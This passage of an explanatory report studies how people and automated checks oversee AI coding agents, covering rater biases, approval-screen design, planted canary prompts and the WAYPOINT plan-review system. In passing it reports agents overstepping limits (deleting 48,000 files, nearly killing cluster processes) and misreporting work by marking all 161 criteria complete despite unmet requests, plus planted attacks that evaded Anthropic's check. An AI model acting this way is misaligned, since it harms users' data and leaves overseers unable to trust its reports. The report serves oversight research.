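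The past cases still influenced the models after the recorded decisions were removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests, by 13 to 41 points, when the similar cases clearly deserved approval than when they clearly deserved denial. In one example, a holiday guest's complaint that the hot water ran out after ten minutes looked minor next to complaints from guests who had no water at all. The study concerned refunds, but an AI reviewer might similarly judge a moderately risky deletion harmless when it sees the deletion beside a few disasters.

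Model raters can also judge by results alone, overlooking faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among known biases. A model may also favour longer answers that are no better. An agent that reached the right result by luck, or described its plan at length, could get a better rating than it deserved.

Warning a model about a bias could backfire. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss for more than an equal gain. The stronger the loss aversion in the research, the more the models showed afterwards, even when the summaries described it as a bias. The experiments didn't cover rare events, but a developer who tells a model rater about research showing that people neglect rare harms should check that the model doesn't start neglecting them too.

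Model raters have one advantage over people for rare harms. A model can read 1,000 simulated outcomes of a single action, which no person would do, and give each one a numerical value. Ordinary software can then average the values, so the result doesn't depend on how the model weighs a long record. The simulator still has to produce the harm about as often as it really occurs.

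## Designing approval screens and review routines

The companies that build and use agents decide what an approval screen shows, how often it appears and what overseers are told afterwards. The table lists eight things they could change. Only the last has been tested in controlled trials with people reviewing agents' work. The evidence for the other seven comes mostly from studies of gambles, investments and medicine, so applying it to approvals is an inference.

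| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the consequence, its frequency and whether anyone can undo it | The overseer never thinks of the harm | Similar formats in medicine |
| Let people draw sample outcomes | People misread odds on a page | Experiments on probability puzzles and investments |
| Preview the action | The overseer can't tell what a command will touch | Inference |
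| Plant test prompts | Reviewers stop reading because nothing is ever wrong | A similar practice in airport security |
| Warn before the first approval | A harmless record outweighs a later warning | Experiments with gambles |
| Report outcomes to the approver | The approver never hears of the harm | One small coding study, with no comparison group |
| Reserve prompts for irreversible actions | Attention fades over many prompts | Indirect evidence from Anthropic |
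| Show the assumptions behind a plan or answer | The text hides what it depends on | Trials with 16 and 12 people |

### The consequence beside the action

A label such as "clean up old website files" leaves readers to work out the possible harm themselves. The screen could instead state what might go wrong, how often it does, and whether anyone could fix it.

Medical fact boxes do something similar. The one that Hertwig and Wulff reproduce compares two groups of children with ear infections, one given antibiotics and the other a sugar pill. Their vaccination figures show why both groups matter. Between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 children who get the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have a seizure brought on by fever. But if 10,000 unvaccinated people are exposed to rubella between the 12th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, the virus harms an estimated 320 to 1,800 unborn children, compared with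 3 to 54 among the vaccinated.

A fact box for an agent's deletion might look like this, with invented figures:

| For every 10,000 deletions like this one | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loses the only copy of their work (40 hours to redo) | 10 times | Never |
| The disk fills up and a nightly job fails (2 hours to fix) | Never | 40 times |
| Someone has to tidy up by hand (1 minute) | Never | 10,000 times |

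Approving loses 10 × 40 = 400 hours in total. Refusing loses about 247 hours, 80 to repairs and about 167 to tidying. Refusing therefore saves about 153 hours over 10,000 requests, or 55 seconds per request. An overseer who spent a minute reading this box every time would lose more time than refusing saves. Since the box leads to the same decision every time, a manager could read it once and set a rule.

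The prompt should show whatever differs from one request to the next, above all whether a backup exists. If someone could restore the lost work in ten minutes, the total time lost by approving 10,000 deletions would fall from 400 hours to less than two, and approving would be clearly right. Software can check for a backup more reliably than it can estimate a probability. Anthropic already gives such facts to the automated check in Claude Code. The check is given the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the computer. A person's approval screen could display the same facts.

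### Too much caution, and odds that are hard to read

Spelling out a rare harm may lead overseers to refuse too much. Suppose a deletion saves one minute and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss. It's worth approving if the loss would take less than 1,000 minutes to repair. Under the 1992 formula, a reader would give the stated chance about eight times its actual weight, and so would wrongly refuse deletions when the repair would take between about 119 and 1,000 minutes. The formula is unreliable for such small probabilities, though.

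Extra caution is sometimes useful. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of second-hand smoke, which caused about 7,300 lung-cancer deaths a year among some 58 million exposed people in the United States, or roughly one death for every 8,000 people. People who overweight this risk may be more willing to support restrictions on smoking. A company might similarly accept some unnecessary refusals of actions that nobody can reverse, but find them wasteful for routine file edits.

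How a screen expresses the odds also matters. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, and an automatic check flags 90 percent of harmful deletions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Many people would guess that a flagged deletion is probably harmful. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, make the answer easier to find. Of 10,000 deletions, 10 are harmful, and the check flags 9 of them along with about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. So only 9 of the about 109 flagged deletions are harmful, or roughly 1 in 12.

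Counts, or natural frequencies, help people with this kind of problem, but often not enough. Weber, Binder and Krauss, in a paper collected in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), ask why only 24 percent of people can solve such problems even in this format. A screen should therefore do the calculation and show "about 1 in 12 flagged deletions is harmful", instead of giving overseers the numbers to work it out themselves.

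### Drawing outcomes before deciding

Software could also let people draw sample outcomes before they decide, while still showing the description. Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, gave people seven well-known probability problems, with and without simulated outcomes. Even people with little knowledge of statistics answered accurately after seeing simulated outcomes one at a time, and many preferred this format. A second experiment, in which people used statistical results to make investment judgments, had the same outcome.

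Simulation helps only if the outcomes are representative. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) distinguishes "kind" experience, which gives an accurate picture of the odds, from misleading experience. Kind experience can improve on a description that people struggle to understand, but a clear description is better than misleading experience. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 times, an overseer who has approved it 300 times without harm has had misleading experience.

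*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways to show investors an investment's risk: numbers, sampled returns, graphs and a "risk tool" that combined them. *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2014) reports that people who used the combined tool put more money into the risky fund. But those people drew only 14.5 returns on average, which is too few to reliably include rare ones.

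In their main experiment, Bradbury and colleagues gave 105 students in Zurich about $25 each to invest in one of five products, which ranged from a guaranteed return to an unprotected share index. The students read a full description and chose a product, then had to draw 130 sample returns and choose again. After drawing, 35.2 percent switched to a riskier product and 16.2 percent to a safer one. Lucky or unlucky samples can't easily explain this, because three quarters of the students saw between 8 and 16 yearly losses of more than 20 percent, when about 12 were expected.

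The students also understood the risks better after drawing simulated outcomes, and on average did not regret their riskier choices. Simulated experience may help investors whom a description has made too nervous. An overseer who reacted the same way would approve more actions, which helps only if they had been refusing too many.

For an agent's rare harms, even 130 fair draws would be misleading. At one in 1,000, 88 percent of overseers would see no harm at all. A designer would have to include harmful outcomes deliberately and say how rare they really are. Suppose the software shows 20 outcomes of a deletion that saves one minute, and 2 of them lose 2,400 minutes. The plain average is −239 minutes. To correct it, one multiplies each outcome by its true probability divided by the share of the sample it makes up. A harmful outcome gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a harmless one 0.999/0.9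 = 1.11. The average is then

[18 × 1.11 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 × (1 − 2,400)] / 20 = −1.4 minutes,

which is the deletion's actual expected value. Without the correction, the deletion looks 170 times worse than it is.

Few people could make this correction in their heads, so the screen should show the true rate and the corrected average. Even that may not be enough, because in experiments where people could see the exact odds throughout, the outcomes they experienced still changed their choices. Deliberately over-representing harm may therefore leave overseers too cautious, though this matters less when the action is irreversible.

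### Rehearsing the action

For an agent, the nearest thing to a sample outcome is a dry run, in which a program lists what a command would do without doing it. The version-control program Git can list the files that a clean-up would remove. Unlike a simulated sample, which shows what might happen in similar cases, a dry run shows what this command would do to these files. In Davidov's case, a list made by ordinary software instead of the agent might have shown that the folder the agent took to be empty held thousands of photos.

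A dry run has to follow the same path as the real command. The agent that deleted 48,000 files followed pointers into live working folders, so a preview that listed only the folder names would have looked harmless. Files can also change between the preview and the real run, and a preview can't show who will need a file next month.

Long previews can give false reassurance, because overseers may only glance at 200 familiar file names. The display could put exceptions first, such as files with no backup or files opened this week. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of selective transparency, in which builders choose what to show according to the task and the user. They suggest simple summaries and automatic alerts for a beginner, and detailed records for an expert doing high-stakes work.

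Agents can also rehearse on a copy of the system. Twenty ordinary runs would catch common failures, but they would have a 98 percent chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Testers would do better to create dangerous conditions, such as a missing backup, a full disk or a folder that points somewhere unexpected.

### Prompts that are only tests

Overseers are rarely asked to approve a dangerous action, so an employer could plant some test cases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose putting known errors, called canaries, into an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Airport security has a similar practice, threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. This shows that such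 tests can be run during live work. But screeners look for objects in a picture, whereas overseers have to work out consequences, so a method that works for screeners may not work for overseers.

If one approval prompt in 50 is a planted bad example, a reviewer has a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of seeing none in 50 prompts. Without planted examples, if one prompt in 1,000 is bad, the chance is 95 percent. Planted examples therefore make bad prompts common enough to be worth looking for.

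It is less certain how much test prompts would change behaviour. The crude reviewer described earlier reads a prompt only if at least one of ten remembered prompts was bad. With a harm rate of one in 1,000, they read 1 percent of prompts and lose an average of 9.93 minutes per prompt. If one prompt in 50 is a test, and missing it is unpleasant enough to remember, they read 19 percent and lose 8.7 minutes. If one in ten is a test, they read 65 percent and lose 5.4 minutes, not counting the time they spend on the tests. A reviewer who read every prompt would lose only 3 minutes per prompt.

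Tests also measure how well people review, but the results accumulate slowly. If one prompt in 50 is a test, a reviewer who sees 500 prompts will meet about ten tests. Someone who catches five of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. That range is too wide to judge an individual, but 100 such reviewers would give 1,000 results and an overall rate accurate to about 3 percentage points.

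People who expect tests may also refuse more harmless requests. Take 1,000 real prompts, one of which would waste 2,400 minutes if approved. Suppose tests raise the share of dangerous prompts that people catch from 14 to 50 percent, and the share of harmless ones they refuse from 1 to 5 percent. The extra catches save 0.36 × 2,400 = 864 minutes on average, but people wrongly refuse about 40 more requests. The tests are worthwhile only if each mistaken refusal wastes less than about 22 minutes.

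If one approval prompt in 50 is a test and one in 1,000 is a real danger, about 20 of every 21 alarming prompts are tests. Reviewers could learn that an alarming prompt is probably a test, which does no damage if approved. Rewarding them for each test they catch would give them a reason to treat every prompt as real. The system should also tell them whether a prompt was a test right after they decide on it. Otherwise, after a test, they may go on believing that the agent really tried to delete payroll records.

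Secret tests could make staff trust their employer less, so it would be safer to announce that tests will happen without saying when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the style of the tests while missing real dangers that look different.

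### Warnings at the start, reports afterwards

In the gamble experiments, a warning had more effect before the first choice than after 50 safe ones, so an approval screen should warn an overseer at the first deletion request. Hertwig and Wulff add that descriptions have less influence when they become too complex, which is a reason to include only the most serious risks. However, a warning may frighten an overseer into no longer using the agent, as with the hot-stove effect.

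Warnings come too late for people who already have a long harmless record. To illustrate how such a record can reassure people, Hertwig and Wulff apply Laplace's rule of succession to residents living near Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. After *n* harmless outcomes and no harmful ones, the rule puts the chance that the next will be harmful at

1 / (n + 2).

After 300 harmless approvals, the estimated chance that the next one will cause harm is one in 302. That estimate is reasonable if the next request resembles the earlier ones, but it means little if the agent has just gained access to a live database. A screen could point out the change: "Your last 300 approvals were for test folders, but this one is for customer data." This presents the request as the start of a new situation, where a warning may have more influence. Nobody has yet shown that this works with overseers.

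Approvers also need to hear about harm that appears later. After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their work had turned out, they fixed more silent defects, although practice may explain the improvement. But a message after every approval could add to the safe experience that leads people to neglect rare harms, because nearly all the messages would report that nothing had gone wrong.

A monthly report on everyone's approvals would avoid this. It might list the 30,000 deletions approved across the company, 30 of which destroyed work that somebody needed, and the 300 approved by this overseer, none of which did. The report could also describe one case in full, including the original prompt and what happened next, since Hertwig and Wulff note that stories keep more of the quality of experience than statistics do. People judge decisions too harshly when they know the outcome was bad,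 and the prompt would let them check whether whoever approved the action could have foreseen the harm.

Somebody first has to connect the harm to the approval that allowed it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident, who reports it and who can demand the agent's records. They would also count failures of method as incidents, such as an analysis that reaches a plausible answer by an unacceptable route.

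### Fewer prompts

Suppose 950 of every 1,000 prompts concern actions that anyone could easily undo, and the one serious harm is among the other 50. If the overseer sees only those 50, one prompt in 50 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. This is the same rate as with planted tests, but without fake prompts. The overseer can also spend 20 times as long on each prompt.

Users already reduce the number of prompts by writing standing permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. Many of these permissions allow almost any command. A better filter would depend on what each command affects, because the same command can be harmless in a scratch folder and disastrous in a shared one.

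The risk is that the filter classes a dangerous action as reversible, so nobody looks at it. Overseers may also rely on the filter to remove the worst cases, as people in Yan's study perhaps did.

### Plans that show what they rest on

The most developed answer to incomplete descriptions is WAYPOINT, a system Felder and colleagues built for reviewing coding agents' plans. Each plan opens with the agent's goal, what it will leave out, which sources it inspected and which it could not reach. The plan then lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. If the agent found support in the project's code, it names the file. Otherwise, it must either link the assumption to a later test or state what would follow if the assumption were false.

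Important choices appear with their reasons and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with success criteria, some that the agent can check by running a command and some that only a person can judge. Technical detail stays hidden until the reader opens it. Developers can comment on any line, reject an assumption or add a criterion. They don't have to confirm each item, because Felder and colleagues feared that requiring confirmation would only produce more automatic clicking. After the developer accepts the plan, the agent carries it out and attaches evidence, such as test output, to each criterion it has checked.

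Sixteen people, mostly developers, used WAYPOINT to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and an agent's ordinary plan mode to plan another. From seeing the first plan to accepting the final one took an average of 18.0 minutes with WAYPOINT and 8.2 without it. The researchers split participants' feedback into separate requests, questions and comments:

| What participants' feedback concerned | WAYPOINT | Ordinary plan mode |
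|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| All feedback, including other kinds | 83 | 54 |

Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that participants had added to WAYPOINT plans, but only 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is rough. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plans involved tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery that never happened. Every finished program passed all the researchers' tests of the required features, including one that lacked the planned changes to the website and mobile app. A reviewer with no list of promises to check it against could have thought that program was complete.

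It's less clear that WAYPOINT helped people decide which plans deserved approval. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly. The study planted no dangers in the plans, and participants never saw the resulting code. Their greater willingness might reflect better plans or just a more convincing presentation.

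In a trial of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display that also listed requirements and assumptions barely changed overall accuracy, which rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent. The display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, possibly because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent counted as met, even when the agent was wrong. WAYPOINT's evidence records are stronger than bare ticks because a reader can inspect the command or its output. But the agents marked as complete all 161 criteria that they could check themselves, even though they had failed to follow two of the participants' requests. One agent had built the server functions for restoring deleted bookmarks but left out the restore screen.

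If a plan has a 1 percent chance of wasting a 40-hour week, the average loss is 24 minutes, so the extra ten minutes of review save time on average only if they raise the chance of catching the problem by about 42 percentage points. If the chance of wasting the week is 10 percent, about 4 points are enough. Participants also seemed to find the longer review more useful when more was at stake. Fourteen of the 16 said WAYPOINT made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one would return to the ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

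### Who should carry the load

Anthropic uses software to handle routine approvals. When its automated check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic reports that the check internally stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 running units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. In a trial with Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

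Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, because it sells the product and says that customers who use the check get more work done. Its evidence against routine human review is still substantial, since the testers in its trial blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. But the danger was clear from the text of those commands, and the trial did not test cases where the overseer has information that the software can't get, such as which folder holds a client's only photographs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on.

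Mitchell and colleagues would object that this leaves people with the hardest decisions and the least practice. They draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They want developers and employers to support overseers' thinking directly. A screen might have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could rotate staff between tasks, have them do some work without AI and make sure approvers don't benefit from saying yes.

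This position paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation. It acknowledges early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much. It also accepts automated checks for matters that need no judgment, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about what happens to the overseers who remain. The paper argues that developers should care too, because if a tired overseer's quick approvals become training data, agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

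Passi, who also co-wrote that paper, and Singh put more weight on who has the power to act. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They think builders should let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that produced it, and organisations that deploy agents should give overseers training, time and the authority to stop the agent or demand a rerun. These duties would apply even with excellent automated checks, because somebody still has to decide which errors are tolerable and who repairs them.

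Their argument also implies a limit to what better screens can achieve. In the first invented deletion example, reading a prompt was worthwhile if it took less than 72 seconds, but an employer who expects someone to clear 200 prompts in an hour allows only 18 seconds for each.
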